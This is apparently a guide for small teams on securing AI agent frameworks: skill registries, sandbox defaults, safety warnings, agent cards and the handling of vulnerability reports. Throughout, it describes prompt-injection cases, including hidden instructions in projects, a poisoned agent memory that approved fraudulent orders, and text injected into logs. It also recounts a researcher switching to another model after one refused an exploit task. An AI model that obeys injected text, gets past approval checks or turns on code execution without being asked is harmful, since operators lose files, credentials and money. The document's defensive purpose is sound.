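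A new project is safest without an open registry. The team can keep a few dozen skills in its own repository and review each change as it would any other code. Operators can still install a stranger's skill from a folder, but they have to choose to, and the framework can show them the full instructions first.

A team that does accept uploads from strangers can use several inexpensive measures:

- Record a digital fingerprint of each approved version, and have the framework refuse any skill whose files no longer match it.
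- Scan for encoded text, downloads from unfamiliar sites and requests for passwords, and hold suspicious skills for a person to read.
- Reject any skill that asks the operator to run a command or install a program by hand, unless a reviewer has checked that program too.
- Make new accounts wait several days before their first skill appears, and compare each upload with skills that the team has removed.
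- Publish a list of removed skills that the framework checks at start-up, so that a removal also reaches people who have already installed one.

A scan is the easiest of these to run but also the easiest to evade, because an attacker can run the same scanner and reword the skill until it passes. The waiting period delays honest authors by a few days, but it also delays anyone trying to replace a banned skill. OpenClaw lists integrity checks for skills among the goals of its security programme.

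In some frameworks, each skill is supposed to list the tools it needs. The list helps only if the framework enforces it, which is difficult when the skill is text. Once that text is in the prompt, the model may follow it using a tool that the skill didn't list but another skill needs. To prevent this, the framework would have to limit the tools available for the whole task or run the skill in a separate agent with fewer permissions.

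### The case for permissive defaults

OpenClaw's maintainers know that their defaults are permissive, and they defend them. They designed the software for one person using a computer they control. That person wants an assistant that can act, and one that stops at every command gets little done overnight. In *Safer Than YOLO*, the project says it wants to protect people "without taking away operator choice". Version 2.0 cut many configuration steps so that newcomers could start their first conversation sooner.

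Frequent approval prompts may not protect people. Chavez, writing on a personal website, argues that people end up approving by reflex, which is "worse than no gate at all", presumably because they still feel protected. The UT Austin lecture *Permissions and sandboxing* lists the belief that more prompts mean more safety as a common misunderstanding. Both are plausible opinions rather than measurements of how operators behave.

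Approval fatigue is a good reason to avoid constant prompts, and a sandbox can reduce them while making an agent safer. When the sandbox in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, is on, the agent can run commands without asking for each one because the operating system enforces the limits. However, Anthropic also leaves its sandbox off by default. The sandbox needs an additional Linux system to work on Windows, and it covers shell commands but not the agent's own file tools. A volunteer project with fewer resources than Anthropic has some excuse for not making a sandbox the default.

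OpenClaw offers a compromise called auto mode. Commands on an approved list run immediately, and a second model reviews the others. It can allow a single command that it rates as low-risk, and it passes uncertain cases to a person. This should reduce prompts to the user, but text designed to fool the first model might also fool the reviewer, and OpenClaw's announcement gives no error rates. The project left the default unchanged and said it might reconsider if auto mode proved useful.

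The appeal to operator choice is a weaker argument for permissive defaults, because operators can relax a strict default, and those who don't know they have a choice will keep whatever default they are given. The assumption of a single trusted operator also fails once the agent reads email from strangers or installs their skills.

Stricter defaults are feasible for this kind of software. NVIDIA's *Which Open-Source Stack Adds Policy-Based Security Guardrails to an OpenClaw Assistant?* (2026) describes NemoClaw, which runs OpenClaw in a sandbox with a short list of permitted network addresses and prompts the operator about any other. Most of Pirch and colleagues' attacks still worked against NemoClaw, though fewer than against OpenClaw. NemoClaw's list includes GitHub and Telegram, either of which could receive leaked data.

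A small team could let the agent work freely inside one folder and have it ask the user only before it does something with wider effects, such as contacting a new website, writing to a new person, spending money or changing files elsewhere. The team can then watch a few newcomers use the agent for an hour and count the prompts. If the newcomers start approving prompts without reading them, the team should widen what the sandbox permits or remove a tool, since another prompt would not help. On an operating system where the sandbox does not work, the agent can start with commands switched off. Operators who need commands can turn them on with a setting whose name makes the danger clear. OpenClaw, for example, starts the names of its riskiest options with "dangerously".

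## Writing the warning and the safety documentation

Even with safe defaults, the operator decides which computer to run the agent on, which files to give it and when to stop it. Most small teams cover these decisions in a short warning in the README. Several well-known warnings use nearly the same wording, which OpenAI wrote in 2021 for software that was not an agent.

### Where the standard warning came from

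HumanEval tests whether a model can write short programs by running the model's code against prepared tests. When OpenAI released HumanEval in 2021, it warned users in the README not to run such code outside "a robust security sandbox". OpenAI also disabled the line that runs the code by turning it into a comment, which Python ignores. To use HumanEval, a researcher had to open the file and remove the comment mark, which was directly below a longer warning.

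In that notice, OpenAI said overtly malicious code was highly unlikely, but added that the code might "act destructively due to a lack of model capability or alignment". That means a model might do damage by mistake, or because training gave it aims its developers did not want.

The README for *Darwin Gödel Machine*, an agent that rewrites its own code, has a warning with almost the same sentence as OpenAI's notice. The resemblance is too close to be a coincidence, although the project's acknowledgements mention only two benchmarks. HyperAgents, its 2026 successor, copies the Darwin Gödel Machine's warning paragraph word for word. Sakana AI wrote its own warning for the AI Scientist, its paper-writing system.

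| | HumanEval (2021) | Darwin Gödel Machine (2025) and HyperAgents (2026) | The AI Scientist (2024) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hazards | Destructive actions on the user's computer or network | Code that may "behave destructively" | Dangerous packages, web access, runaway processes |
| Precautions | Use a sandbox, then enable the disabled line | Be aware of the risks | Use a container and restrict web access |
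| Test results | None | None | None |
| Who accepts the risk | The user, after taking precautions | Anyone who uses the repository | The user |

Sakana AI's warning is the most useful of these because an operator can act on it. The hazards it lists also match events in the company's own experiments, such as the script that kept relaunching itself.

The Darwin Gödel Machine's warning keeps OpenAI's description of the risk but omits the instruction to use a sandbox. The software does run the agent in a container, so an operator who follows the setup steps gets some protection. But the warning doesn't mention the container, and someone who adapts the code to run without Docker may not realise that they have removed the main safeguard. The warning also comes near the end of the page, after the command that starts the program, so an operator who works down the page will have started the agent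 before reaching it.

The developers improved the warning in one way, by limiting the reassurance to "our current settings and with the models we use". An operator who switches to another model can no longer rely on it. However, the warning does not name the models or settings, so the operator has to look for them elsewhere. The reassurance is also weaker for HyperAgents than for HumanEval because HyperAgents changes its own code over many generations. According to its fuller documentation, assurances about a model's alignment are weakest under those conditions.

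A more serious problem is that OpenAI wrote the sentence for a model that saw only OpenAI's own test problems. An agent that reads email or web pages can receive instructions from strangers and may then act maliciously, however well its developer trained it. Leaving out this risk matters little for the Darwin Gödel Machine, which works on a fixed set of programming tasks. But a team that copied the sentence into the README of an email assistant would be telling operators that malicious behaviour is highly unlikely, when prompt injection is one of the main risks.

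### How copies lose the protection

Nobody can use the software without enabling the line that OpenAI disabled, so every working copy lacks that protection. Anyone who shares a working copy passes on the enabled line.

In 2025, qianxiao1111 offered a set of evaluation scripts, titled *eval*, to a model's repository on Hugging Face. The scripts include a version of HumanEval that someone had already adapted for DeepSeek's coding models and extended to other programming languages. The file still contains OpenAI's notice, with its instruction to enable the next line after taking precautions, but that line is already active. The same notice appears above active lines for Go, JavaScript and C++. The PHP, Bash, TypeScript, C# and Rust versions run the model's code with no notice. The README gives the command for running HumanEval and doesn't mention any risk, so a user can run the whole test without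 seeing the notice.

Hugging Face's *code eval*, a packaged version of the same test, has a better safeguard. It stops and prints the full warning until the user sets the environment variable `HF_ALLOW_CODE_EVAL` to 1, so users see the warning when they try to run the code. Because their permission is stored in their own settings instead of in the file, code execution is disabled by default in a fresh copy of the package.

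A developer can still miss this lock, because the check is in one file and the line that runs the code is in another. Copying only the second file leaves out both the check and the warning. The second file switches off some Python functions for deleting files and starting programs, but this is "NOT a security sandbox", according to a comment in Hugging Face's code, and it has no effect on other languages. For Bash, the scripts that qianxiao1111 shared save the model's answer as a file and run it with the user's permissions for up to ten seconds, which is long enough to delete many files.

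The printed warning also includes instructions for setting the variable from inside a Python program. A researcher who publishes a script that sets the variable has given permission on behalf of everyone who later runs it.

An agent can also give permission for code to run. Gen Agent Trust Hub's *evaluating-code-models* (2026), an automated audit of a skill for testing models that write code, rated the skill high-risk. The skill's documentation recommends a setting for HumanEval and several other tests that allows the model's code to run. The audit classed this as indirect prompt injection, which is an overstatement, because the software cannot score these tests without running the code. But an agent that follows the skill would turn the setting on by itself, without a person having to read anything.

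Some teams warn users about an unsafe default when they could change it. The documentation for EvalScope, another tool for testing models, strongly recommends a sandbox for HumanEval, but by default the tool runs the code directly on the user's computer.

A small team can make its safety check harder to lose by putting it in the same function that runs the model's code. The function can also check for the sandbox, which is more useful than asking whether the operator has read the warning. For example, the team can put a marker file in its container image and have the function stop if the file is missing. Another developer could still delete the check, but would have to do so knowingly.

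### Whether people heed warnings

Most of the evidence on security warnings comes from web browsers. In *You've Been Warned*, Egelman, Cranor and Hong (2008) sent simulated phishing messages to 60 people and observed how they responded to browser warnings. Of those who saw a warning that blocked the page until they made a choice, 79% heeded it. Only one participant heeded a warning that appeared without interrupting them.

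*Alice in Warningland* (Akhawe and Felt, 2013) examined more than 25 million warnings that Chrome and Firefox users saw in ordinary browsing. Users continued past about a quarter of Chrome's malware and phishing warnings and about a tenth of Firefox's. But they continued past 70.2% of Chrome's warnings about insecure connections, compared with a third of Firefox's. So people do heed some warnings, and how often they do varies greatly with the warning's design and the kind of danger.

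A README notice is like a phishing warning that doesn't interrupt the user, and Hugging Face's lock is like one that blocks the page. This suggests that a lock will work better, but the comparison has limits. People who install agents usually know more about computers than the average browser user, and heeding a sandbox warning may take them an hour of installing Docker, whereas heeding a phishing warning takes one click. There appear to be no comparable measurements of how many operators read an agent's safety notice, or how many then set up a sandbox.

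A team can test its warning by asking five people outside the project to install the agent from the README, and then asking each of them which files the agent could delete and how they would stop it. If most of them can't answer, the warning has failed, even if it is accurate.

Some operators won't read the README because they ask a coding agent to install the software. A team can repeat its main precaution in the instruction file that many repositories now keep for coding agents, often called AGENTS.md. *Agent READMEs* (2025), a study of 2,303 such files, found them generally long and hard to read, so the precaution belongs near the top, in one short sentence. The coding agent may still ignore it, which is another reason to build the check into the software.

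### What agent developers disclose

Besides a warning, an operator needs to know what the agent can do and what happened when someone tested it. Few developers publish the results of safety tests. The first AI Agent Index recorded public information about 67 agents as of the end of 2024. Developers had released documentation for 47 of them and code for 33. Only 13 agents had a published safety policy, five had results from the developer's own safety tests, and six had results from outside testers. Most of the agents with formal safety testing came from a few large companies.

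Academic groups built 18 of the 67 agents and released the code for 16 of them, while companies released the code for only 17 of their 49. Open code lets outsiders run their own tests, but it does little to help an operator who needs to decide quickly whether the agent is safe to install.

For the second edition, *The 2025 AI Agent Index*, Staufer, Feng and colleagues covered fewer agents in more depth, collecting up to 45 pieces of information on each of 30 agents as of the end of 2025. They looked for eight kinds of safety information per agent, such as sandboxing, test results and known incidents, and found nothing public for 135 of the 240 entries. Developers reported ability test scores for nine of the 30 agents but disclosed no internal safety test results for 25.

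Only four agents, all from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google, had safety documents about the agent itself: ChatGPT Agent, OpenAI Codex, Claude Code and Gemini 2.5 Computer Use. Even four may be too high, because the safety testing fields in the detailed entry for Claude Code all refer to the document for the model, Claude Opus 4.5, which includes a section on agents.

Leon Staufer said in the University of Cambridge's *Most AI bots lack basic safety disclosures, study finds* that many developers "tick the AI safety box" by reporting on the underlying model while disclosing little about the agent itself. A small team that writes only "see the model provider's safety report" makes the same mistake.

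The 2025 Index shows very little about small teams, because its entry rules favour large ones. An agent needed at least 10,000 searches or 20,000 GitHub stars, unless it came from a company that was worth at least $1 billion or belonged to certain industry groups. It also had to handle general tasks and be usable without programming knowledge, which excludes most frameworks and research code. Staufer and colleagues considered the AI Scientist and SWE-agent, an academic coding agent, but included neither. All 30 agents in the Index come from companies. Browser Use, a start-up with an open-source framework, is probably the closest to a small team.

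The two editions also cannot show whether disclosure has improved, because they cover different kinds of agents and only nine fields stayed the same, according to the AI Agent Index's *Further Details*. The share of developers who answered requests for corrections fell from 36% in the first edition to 23% in the second. Staufer and colleagues attribute the fall to the loss of the academic groups, which had answered more often. This suggests that small groups are willing to share information when asked.

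### From model cards to agent cards

A model card is a short document that accompanies a trained model. Mitchell, Wu and colleagues (2019) proposed the format in *Model Cards for Model Reporting*, with nine parts:

- Model details: who built the model, when, which version it is and under what licence.
- Intended use: what the model is for, who should use it and which uses to avoid.
- Factors: conditions that may change its performance, such as the group a person belongs to or the camera that took a photograph.
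- Metrics: how the developers measured performance, and why they chose those measures.
- Evaluation data: what they tested the model on.
- Training data: what the model learned from.
- Quantitative analyses: the results, broken down by the factors above.
- Ethical considerations: sensitive data, possible harms and what the developers did about them.
- Caveats and recommendations: remaining doubts and advice for users.

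The model card format works for a program that takes an input and returns an answer, but it has no section for what an agent can access. The same model could run one agent that reads a single folder and another that controls a bank account, and its card would be identical for both.

An agent card describes the whole system. In the first AI Agent Index, each card had 33 fields, including one for everything the agent can observe and another for every action it can take. The 2025 edition added fields for when the agent must ask for approval, how it identifies itself to other people, how it behaves on websites, and which incidents have occurred. The table below combines the fields from both editions that a small team is likely to need. The entries, including the test results, are invented. They describe an agent that repairs bugs in Python projects and proposes the fixes on GitHub.

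| Field | What it covers | Example entry |
|---|---|---|
| Description and intended use | The agent's purpose, release date and unsuitable uses | Repairs bugs in Python projects. Released May 2026. Not for projects that contain customer data |
| Developer | Who is responsible, where they are and which safety policies they follow | Three researchers at one university. No written safety policy |
| Model | Which models it can use, and which one the team tested | Works with any model. Tested with one |
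| Planning and memory | How it chooses its next step and what it keeps between tasks | Plans one step at a time. Keeps nothing after a task ends |
| What it can observe | Files, websites, messages and other inputs | The project folder and the project's GitHub page |
| What it can do | Every action that changes something | Edits and deletes files in the folder, runs commands, posts on the project's GitHub page |
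| Available parts | Whether outsiders can inspect the code, data, documentation and model | Code, prompts and test logs are public. The model is not |
| Autonomy and approval | How much it does without a person, and which actions need permission | Runs without approval until it posts a fix |
| Monitoring and stopping | How the operator sees what it is doing and ends it | Live log. One command stops everything |
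| Identification and web conduct | Whether it tells people and websites that it is an AI, and whether it obeys sites' rules for bots | Labels every GitHub post as AI-written. Visits no other sites |
| Safeguards and sandbox | What limits its actions, and whether the limit is on by default | Container, on by default |
| Ability tests | Results on its intended task | Repaired 88 of 200 bugs |
| Safety tests | Which risks the team or outsiders tested, how, and what they found | Deleted a needed file in 6 of 200 runs. Obeyed planted instructions in 9 of 60. No outside testers |
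| Flaws and incidents | How to report a flaw, and what has already gone wrong | See SECURITY.md. One user lost uncommitted work in June 2026 |

Two of these fields cause confusion. "What it can do" should list the agent's actual permissions, which are often broader than its purpose requires. The agent in the example exists to repair code, but it can run any command inside its container. The other field is autonomy, which Staufer and colleagues grade from level 1, where the user directs the work, to level 5, where the user can only watch. Many agents can operate at several levels depending on their settings, so a team should give the default level and name the setting that raises it.

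The researchers also distinguish between "none found", meaning they could find no information, and "none", meaning they confirmed that something does not exist. A team can spare its readers this uncertainty by filling in every field. Writing "We have not tested for prompt injection" takes a few seconds and gives an operator far more information than a blank field.

The first Index gave no scores, partly because its developers worried that companies would "game" such a format by disclosing information selectively. A small team may instead be tempted to fill in every field once and never update it. The model, permissions and test results go out of date fastest, so a team that can maintain only a few fields should choose those.

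### Rewriting a vague warning

Suppose the team behind the invented bug-fixing agent begins by copying the Darwin Gödel Machine's warning. In about 65 words, its README then tells operators that the software runs untrusted code, that they should be aware of the risks, that malicious behaviour is highly unlikely, that destructive behaviour is possible and that they accept these risks by using the repository. A more useful version might read:

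> **Read this before installing.** This agent runs commands written by a language model without asking you first. It can delete or change any file in the project folder you give it. If a stranger has hidden instructions in the project, the agent may follow them, for example by posting your private files on GitHub. Do not use it on projects that contain passwords, customer data or medical records. Before you start, save a copy of the project where the agent cannot reach it, and create a new key for your model account with a $20 spending limit. Then run `./run-safe`, which starts the agent in a container that holds only the project folder and can contact only GitHub. The agent will not start outside the container. To stop it, run `./stop-all`. We ran version 1.2 on Linux 200 times with the model named in the agent card. It never changed a file outside the project folder, but in 6 runs it deleted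 a file that the project needed. When we hid instructions in the project, it obeyed them in 9 of 60 runs. We have not tested other models, macOS or Windows. To report a security flaw, see SECURITY.md.

The new warning goes at the top of the README, above the installation commands, so that operators see it before they install the code.

The first paragraph replaces "behave destructively" with a specific loss, deleted files. This is a realistic danger, as *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) counts 158 public reports of confirmed harm from agents misusing their access to files. The paragraph also drops the claim that malicious behaviour is highly unlikely, because the team has no evidence for it and its own test with hidden instructions suggests otherwise.

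The numbered steps replace the advice to be aware with actions the operator can finish and check. The backup comes first because the container does not protect the project folder, which the agent must be able to change. The operator doesn't have to remember the third step, because the agent won't start without the container.

The sentence about unsuitable projects helps some readers decide not to install the agent. A hospital programmer can't tell from a general statement that the software carries risks whether the hospital's records are a special problem.

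The test results include the number of runs because a result of zero failures can mislead without it. If the agent changed no outside files in 200 runs, the true rate could still be as high as about 1.5%. At that rate, the chance of seeing no failures in 200 runs is 0.985^200, or about 5%. As a rule of thumb, a team that sees no failures in *n* runs can rule out, with 95% confidence, only rates above 3/*n*. After only ten runs without a failure, a team could not rule out a failure rate of one in four. The results also apply only to one version and one model, so the warning names the version, identifies the model and lists what the team has not tested.

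The warning includes the stop command because an operator who sees files disappearing has no time to search the documentation. The command should stop the whole container, since closing the terminal window may leave some of the agent's programs running.

The warning no longer includes the sentence in which the operator accepts the risk. Open-source licences usually include a disclaimer already, and repeating it doesn't make anyone safer and takes up space in a text that people may only skim.

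The new warning is about three times as long as the old one, and some operators will stop reading after the first paragraph, so the hazards and the steps come before the test results. If the people who try the installation still miss the steps, the team can move the results to the agent card and leave a link. The team should also make its release script stop when the version number in the warning differs from the version being released, so that someone has to repeat the tests or remove the old figures.

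## Receiving and handling security reports

Outsiders will find flaws in an agent however well its team documents it. On GitHub, the usual place to explain how to report them is SECURITY.md. In a study of 711 GitHub issues about this file, 79.5% were requests to add it. This suggests that people notice when the file is missing, though it doesn't show how much safer the file makes a project.

### From a private report to a public advisory

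Suppose a student finds that a small team's email assistant skips its approval prompt whenever a command contains a line break. A public issue would inform attackers at the same time as the team, so the student needs a private way to report it. GitHub has a private reporting feature that a project can turn on in its settings. It keeps the report, the discussion and a private copy of the code in one place. An email address also works if at least two people read it and it will still exist after the current students graduate.

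The team should state in SECURITY.md which versions it still fixes, which programs and websites the policy covers, and which protections it promises. If those protections include approval prompts, a student who finds a way to bypass them knows that the problem is in scope.

A maintainer then acknowledges the report and gives a date for the next update. OpenClaw's trust page sets these targets:

| Severity | First response | Assessment | Target for a fix |
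|---|---|---|---|
| Critical, such as letting an outsider run commands | 24 hours | 48 hours | 7 days |
| High | 48 hours | 5 days | 30 days |
| Medium | 5 days | 14 days | 90 days |
| Low | 14 days | 30 days | Best effort |

On the same page, OpenClaw promises to acknowledge every complete report within 48 hours, which conflicts with its slower targets for medium and low severity. Three volunteers should promise less, such as a reply within a week. If they keep that promise, the student has a reason to wait, whereas a missed 24-hour deadline may persuade the student to publish. OpenClaw also promises not to take legal action against researchers who act in good faith, and a small team can easily make the same promise.

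Next, the team reproduces the flaw on a disposable machine without real credentials, since the report may contain a working attack. Teams that use an agent to sort reports need the same precautions, because a report from a stranger can contain a prompt injection.

The team fixes the code in the private copy, writes a test that fails on the old version, and asks the student to try the fix. It then publishes the new version and an advisory together. The advisory lists the affected versions, the fixed version, what an attacker could do, and a temporary precaution for operators who can't update yet. It credits the student unless they prefer to stay anonymous. A company that sells its software in the EU may have to report the flaw to the authorities if attackers are already using it.

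### Whether prompt injection counts as a flaw

This procedure works for almost any software, but with agents, maintainers and researchers disagree about whether a successful prompt injection is a security flaw in the framework or a known property of the model.

Maintainers who exclude such reports have practical reasons. They cannot retrain the model. A report that one web page fooled one model often doesn't identify any code to fix, and somebody can write a different page the next day. If maintainers treated each example as a separate vulnerability, these reports could crowd out reports of flaws they can fix.

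Critics of the exclusion focus on the harm an attack can do. The Next Web's *Anthropic, Google, and Microsoft paid AI agent bug bounties, then kept quiet* argues that an attacker who steals a GitHub token through prompt injection can do the same harm as one who exploits a conventional programming error. The three companies paid researchers for reports about their agents but did not publish advisories, so operators had no notice from them that they needed to act. The framework's author also has more influence than the exclusion implies. The author can't stop a model from acting on a malicious email, but can prevent the model from accessing the token.

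OpenClaw has changed its policy on security reports over time. On 8 February 2026 Jamieson O'Reilly, the project's security lead, revised its *Security Policy* (2026). That version excluded reports about exposure to the public internet, uses that the documentation advised against, and all "prompt injection attacks". It described the project as a labour of love with no budget for bounties (payments for reporting flaws) and asked people to send code changes instead.

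OpenClaw was already less strict in practice than its policy, which excluded prompt injection. According to the GitLab Advisory Database, version 2026.2.13 fixed a flaw that let an outsider write text into OpenClaw's logs, where a language model might later read the text and follow it.

The OpenClaw policy shipped with release 2026.2.22 still contained the full exclusion. Two days later, OpenClaw added a list of common false alarms that covered injection only "without a boundary bypass", but left the full exclusion further down the same file. A later, undated version of OpenClaw's *Security Policy* resolves the contradiction by excluding an injection only if the attack doesn't get past a protection such as authentication, the rules on tools or the sandbox. The statement about bounties is unchanged.

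An advisory from May 2026 illustrates the narrower rule. OpenClaw lets an agent change some of the program's settings, and the code kept a list of those the agent must not change. According to the GitHub Advisory Database's *OpenClaw's gateway config mutation guard allowed unsafe model-driven config writes* (2026), the list was not kept up to date as the number of settings grew. A model under a stranger's influence could change how commands ran or where credentials went, and the changes survived a restart. OpenClaw rated the flaw high severity because the list was supposed to separate the model's authority from the operator's.

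Rapid7 describes an earlier hole in the same check, which affected versions before 2026.4.20. OpenClaw repaired the check in version 2026.4.23 by replacing the list of forbidden settings with a short list of permitted ones. If a developer now forgets to update the list, the agent loses access to a harmless setting instead of gaining access to a dangerous one.

Under the heading sentence "Nothing is out of scope", OpenClaw's trust page lists components that include the phone apps, the skill registry and third-party plug-ins. People may therefore report problems in any part of the project, but the sentence leaves open which problems count as vulnerabilities, so it is not necessarily the complete reversal it appears to be. It is also probably not the project's latest position. The February policy already linked to a trust page, and the *Security trust model* in OpenClaw's documentation still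 lists injection without a bypass among the findings that maintainers close without action. A researcher who read only the trust page could spend a week on a report that the project then rejects.

The boundary rule is reasonable, but it lets a project reduce its number of vulnerabilities by promising fewer protections. Suppose a stranger's email causes the model to delete a folder while OpenClaw's approval prompts and sandbox are off, as they are by default. The attack may cross no boundary, in which case the report is out of scope even though the operator has lost the folder. If the operator had turned approvals on and the same email got around them, the bypass would count as a vulnerability.

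Attacks on an agent's memory are a harder case. The Next Web describes attackers who altered the memory of a company's purchasing agent so that it used an order approval limit of $500,000 instead of $10,000. The agent approved $5 million in fraudulent orders before anyone noticed. OpenClaw excludes attacks that require write access to the agent's memory files, reasoning that anyone who can edit them already has the operator's trust. But an agent can write to its own memory, so a stranger might plant a false note there by email without direct access to the files.

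A small team can adopt OpenClaw's later rule with one addition. It should privately handle any attack that gets around a promised protection, and publish an advisory. It should do the same if a prompt injection causes serious harm under the default settings, even when every protection worked as designed, because the flaw is then in the defaults. The team can add other working injections to its test suite and its public list of known limitations.

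### Hundreds of advisories and too many reports

OpenClaw's security advisories accumulated quickly. Fort counted 73 in mid-February 2026, of which his company's AI system had found 15 (*AISLE Becomes the #1 Source for OpenClaw Security Disclosures*). There were 255 by 10 March, according to Gooding's *OpenClaw Advisory Surge Highlights Gaps Between GHSA and CVE Tracking* (2026). An undated tracker in christbowel's *Threat intelligence* lists 297.

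A high count of reported flaws partly reflects how many people were looking for them. Fort's company, AISLE, sells this kind of analysis and has an interest in making the results sound alarming, but the flaws were real and OpenClaw fixed them. The worst was in an add-on for voice calls. The code compared only the end of the caller's number with the approved numbers and accepted a blank number, so an anonymous caller could reach the agent and its tools. Most of the other flaws also let people bypass checks on who could contact the agent or what it could run. One was in the maintainers' own tools.

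Eykholt, Kirat and colleagues (2026), at IBM Research, argue that agents are harder to secure than earlier software because they interact with so many parts of a computer system, but that many of their vulnerabilities belong to classes that earlier software had too. A team without an AI specialist can therefore find a large share of the flaws in its agent through ordinary code review, especially of the code that controls permissions.

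Many of OpenClaw's advisories had a GitHub number but no CVE number. Most companies' scanning tools look for CVE numbers and may miss a flaw without one. VulnCheck, a security company, offered to evaluate 170 advisories for CVE numbers. One OpenClaw maintainer did not answer, and another replied that GitHub's numbers were fine for now. MITRE, which helps run the CVE system, objected to VulnCheck claiming so many advisories at once.

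A small team should request a CVE number through GitHub, but shouldn't delay the fix while it waits. Some experts quoted by Gooding asked why anyone needs a CVE when a public advisory already exists. Josh Bressers of the security company Anchore agreed that other identifiers may be the future, but said many organisations still ignore anything without a CVE. Nick Craig-Wood, who maintains the file-copying program rclone, said the wait for a CVE has grown from two or three days to three or four weeks (Willison, 2026, *Just a rumour of a bug is enough*). He now publishes fixes marked "CVE-PENDING".

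The number of incoming reports is a bigger problem for volunteers. Craig-Wood's project received about 20 security reports through GitHub in its first ten years and more than 40 in one month of 2026. He said handling them took a huge amount of time even with AI tools, but that about 75% contained something worth examining. If that is typical, a team that rejects every machine-written report will miss real flaws.

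OpenClaw instead demands evidence. From release 2026.2.12, OpenClaw required eight items in each report, including steps to reproduce the flaw, its demonstrated impact and advice on fixing it. Maintainers give low priority to reports that lack any of these three, and the policy cites the volume of AI-generated scanner findings as the reason. The 24 February version asks for more:

- the exact file and lines, in a current version of the code;
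- a working demonstration against the latest version;
- an explanation of which protection the attack defeats and why the exclusions do not apply;
- a search for earlier advisories, since maintainers may close later duplicates.

The working demonstration is the most valuable of these because a maintainer can run it. Requiring a proposed fix is more questionable. It filters out careless reports, but it may also discourage an operator who has seen something dangerous happen and cannot program. A proposed fix also proves little about the reporter's understanding, because a language model can easily write a plausible one for a flaw that doesn't exist. A small team could require the demonstration and make the proposed fix optional.

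Maintainers can also use AI to sort reports. In *Introducing Patch the Planet*, Trail of Bits, a security company that works with many open-source projects, reports that even simple tools are good at spotting duplicates, but that models are worse at judging severity and rate everything as critical unless they have guidance. The company got better results when a project documented its threats and severity levels and used AGENTS.md to direct coding agents to those documents. A clear scope also saves time before reports arrive, because outside researchers' tools can read it before they send one.

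### The September 2026 audit

In September 2026 OpenClaw published the results of an audit by Trail of Bits, part of the Patch the Planet programme that Trail of Bits runs with OpenAI. According to OpenAI's *Patch the Planet*, the programme's engineers review findings before sending them to maintainers and help write the fixes. This is much more useful to an overloaded project than another list of possible bugs.

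ClawBeat's *OpenClaw Completes Security Audit* (2026), an AI-generated summary of the project's own account, reports 24 confirmed vulnerabilities. Two were high severity, 16 medium and six low, and none was critical. OpenClaw fixed all the issues it considered actionable in versions 2026.8.1 and 2026.7.33. The auditors used OpenAI's Codex to search the code, and people checked its findings.

Several kinds of mistake recurred, and other agent projects could easily make them:

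- Permissions got lost when a request passed through several steps. For example, an agent that may only read files could ask a second agent to delete one.
- The same thing had more than one internal name, so a rule that blocked one name might miss another.
- The code checked one resource and then acted on a different one. An attacker could exploit this by swapping a file between the check and the action.
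- A long-running task could keep its access after the operator had withdrawn it.

A small team can write a test for each of these in a day or two. The auditors found no critical flaws, but some could remain. OpenAI is not a neutral sponsor because it has ties to OpenClaw, although a separate company did the audit. Maintainers of important open-source projects can apply to join the programme, but a new agent with a few hundred users may not qualify.

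### Less time between a fix and an attack

A fix can reveal the flaw it repairs, because anyone can compare the old and new code, see which check the developers added and work out what an attacker could do without that check. This used to take a skilled person some time, so a project could discuss a patch in public and release it within a week or two. A coding agent can now do the comparison as soon as the patch appears.

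Willison quotes an August 2026 account by Anil Madhavapeddy, a Cambridge professor who helps maintain the OCaml programming language, of developers sharing a security patch for discussion. Within about ten minutes, a website was receiving requests with disguised file paths, a common way to reach files outside the permitted folder. Madhavapeddy took this as evidence that automated systems were watching public repositories. This is only one case, and websites receive many random probes, but the timing and type of request make his explanation plausible.

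He also found that his own agents could discover the flaw from a rough description. *AIs Compress Exploit Timeline* (Schneier, 2026) quotes him as saying that he could have exploited it "well before the public patch was available". Claude Fable refused the task, so he switched to DeepSeek V4 Pro. One provider's refusal therefore gives a project little protection. Attackers may learn where to look from even a vague announcement, such as a warning that an important fix to the file tool is coming next week.

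AI has also made it easier to find flaws than to repair them. In May 2026, Risky Bulletin reported that Anthropic and its partners had found more than 23,000 possible vulnerabilities in over 1,000 open-source projects. They had confirmed more than 1,500 serious ones, but fewer than 100 had been patched. The effort was only six weeks old, so many repairs were probably still under way.

InfoQ's *AI Agents Are Disrupting Open Source Security Disclosure* (2026) reports Madhavapeddy's view that projects need to patch and release faster. Some can, such as aiohttp, a Python networking library whose maintainers merged fixes for eight privately reported issues within hours, according to Trail of Bits. But a volunteer with a full-time job may not see a report until the weekend, so projects have to prepare in advance to respond quickly.

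The most useful change for a small team is to keep the fix private until the release is ready. Maintainers should discuss, write and test it in a private copy of the repository, then publish the code, the installable package and the advisory within minutes of each other. If the automatic tests run only in the public repository, the team should set up a way to run them privately before an emergency occurs. The team should release the fix when a maintainer can stay online for several hours afterwards, in case the update breaks something.

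Even a perfectly timed security release doesn't protect operators who haven't installed it. The framework can check for security releases at start-up and display a short notice. Better still, the team can include a switch for each risky feature, so an operator can turn off the affected tool immediately and update later. Supporting only the latest version saves work, because each additional version needs its own fix and testing.

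### Protecting the account that publishes releases

Operators install updates because they trust the project's name. An attacker who gains control of the publishing account can therefore send malicious code to all of them without finding a flaw in the agent.

This kind of attack hit Microsoft Agent Framework on 17 November 2026. At 20:35 UTC, someone uploaded a poisoned version, 1.26.1, to PyPI, the main public site for Python packages. *Microsoft agent-framework Compromised* (Read, 2026) reports that a second poisoned version, 1.26.2, followed 33 minutes later. Both were gone from PyPI by about 21:30.

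Each version installed a small file that Python runs whenever it starts, so the malicious code ran even if the user never opened the framework. The code collected passwords and keys, including those for cloud services, GitHub and OpenAI, and sent them to a public website that records incoming requests. Its file and function names made it look like ordinary diagnostic software. The second version used different file names, so a search for the original names would have missed it.

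The package normally has about 41,000 downloads a week, or roughly 220 in 55 minutes. The attackers' free account on the recording website captured at most 50 requests. That limits the damage, but one request could contain every key on a company's build server. The number of requests may also exceed the number of victims, because the same computer could send a request each time Python started.

Nobody has publicly confirmed how the attackers got in. KBY Technologies' *Microsoft agent-framework PyPI Package Hijacked* (2026) noted on 22 November that Microsoft had still not explained the attack, which Kovacs (2026) also reported in *Microsoft Agent Framework Releases Poisoned With Credential Stealer*. The evidence suggests that the attackers uploaded the packages directly. Microsoft's repository had no release numbered 1.26.1, its main branch did not contain the malicious code, and the poisoned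 package lacked the source archive that Microsoft normally publishes with its packages.

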